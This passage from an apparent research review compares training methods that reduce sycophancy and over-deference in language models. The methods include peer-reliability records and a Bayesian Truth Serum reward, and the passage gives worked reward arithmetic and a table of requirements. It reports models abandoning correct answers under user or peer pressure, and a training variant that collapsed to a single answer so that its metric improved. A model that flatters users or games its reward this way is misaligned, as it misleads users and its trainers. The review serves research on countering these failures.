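In a harder test, three peers defended wrong answers and one defended the right answer. Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% on MMLU-Pro with the two-stage method, compared with 78.9% after training without the records. A model could not have reached that score by counting votes. However, the MMLU-Pro test had only 90 questions, and the 7.5-point gain on GPQA, which had 40 questions, amounted to three more correct answers.

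The model learns when to defer to a peer more than it learns to judge independently. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash, which used the two stages without training, fell by more than 40% when the historically reliable peer was wrong. The method also does little for a group of identical copies, because they all have about the same record. Zhou and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their tests with ordinary peers, where Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro gained little from a strong peer that was itself Gemini 3 Flash.

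### Rewarding answers that are more common than expected

All the methods so far depend on correct answers at some point in training. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, do without them by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research. The model answers a true-or-false question 64 times under pressure from a user who has stated an opinion. Each response also predicts how many people would answer "true". An answer then earns

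log(actual share of the group / predicted share),

where the predicted share is a kind of average over the group. A second term rewards accurate predictions.

For example, suppose 40 of the 64 responses, or 62.5%, side with the user. If every response predicted that 75% would, siding with the user scores log(0.625/0.75) = −0.18, and disagreeing scores log(0.375/0.25) = +0.41, so training favors the minority. If every response had predicted 50%, the majority would score +0.22 and the minority −0.29. The rule therefore rewards answers that are more common than predicted, whether or not they are in the minority. If all the responses agree and predicted that they would, they score zero, whereas using the consensus as the label would give each one the full reward.

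With the small model SmolLM3-3B, the share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Without pressure, accuracy fell by two points. Training on correct answers with the same algorithm had about the same effect on sycophancy. An older method that trains on labeled examples did slightly better, using about one-eightieth of the compute.

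Several variations did worse, and some did real damage:

- **Without the reward for predictions,** the model ended up giving one answer to everything. With the prompt used in training, it changed its answers much less under pressure, but only because it gave the same answer either way. With an ordinary prompt, changes under pressure rose by 24 points and accuracy under pressure fell by 29.
- **With a related rule, Robust Bayesian Truth Serum,** changes under pressure rose by 11 points and accuracy under pressure fell by 13, even though this rule has stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups.
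- **With three other models** (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), changes under pressure rose by 1 to 3 points with the ordinary prompt, which could easily be chance on a test of 100 questions.

A fifth model, Phi-3, improved, but it also drifted toward a single answer during training. The researchers used correct answers to choose a version from before the drift, so this result depended partly on labels.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that an honest answer earns a higher average reward than a sycophantic one in a large enough group, under assumptions about how the model forms its beliefs. They don't prove that training will make the model answer honestly. They also can't explain why rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as the full rule, since that reward doesn't depend on the answer.

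### Training when nobody can check the answers

The methods differ most in what they require:

| Method | Correct answers in training | Other requirements | Source of pressure or disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning | Yes | None | Copies, and some mixed groups |
| Uncertainty-Driven Policy Optimization | Yes | None | Copies and mixed groups |
| MAPoRL | Through the verifier | A trained verifier | Other agents in training |
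| Epistemic Context Learning | Yes | Peers with different records, one of them reliable | Peers with prepared answers |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | No | Many responses per question, with predictions | Users |

When questions have no answer key, one option is to train models on questions that do and hope that the skill carries over. Liu and colleagues tested their math-trained models on four other kinds of questions, including common sense and medicine. Frequency-based training raised accuracy after debate from 70.7% to 73.8%, but more than half of the gain came from better first answers. Debate itself added 0.2 points after this training, whereas it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points after ordinary training. When the models summarized news articles, debate made the summaries less similar to human-written ones after every kind of training. Some of what the models learned on math apparently carries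 over to other questions, but it mostly keeps debate from making their answers worse.

Outside evidence is another option. Tool checks improved the labels in vote-based training. The frontier study predicts that looking something up or running a tool would raise both resistance and receptivity, even on questions a model can't work out for itself, but the researchers have not tested this.

The Bayesian Truth Serum needs neither, but it addresses only deference. It compares an answer with the model's own beliefs, so it cannot correct copies that sincerely believe 7 + 8 − 3 is 15. It could in principle reduce deference to peers. Researchers could show the model a debate in which most copies answered 15, collect 64 revised answers to that same transcript, and have the model predict the other answers each time it responds. If the model expected nearly every response to follow the majority, responses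 that kept 12 would earn more whenever they were more common than predicted. Mytsyk and colleagues tested only pressure from users, so it is unknown whether this works in a debate. The training would also have to begin while some copies still disagreed.
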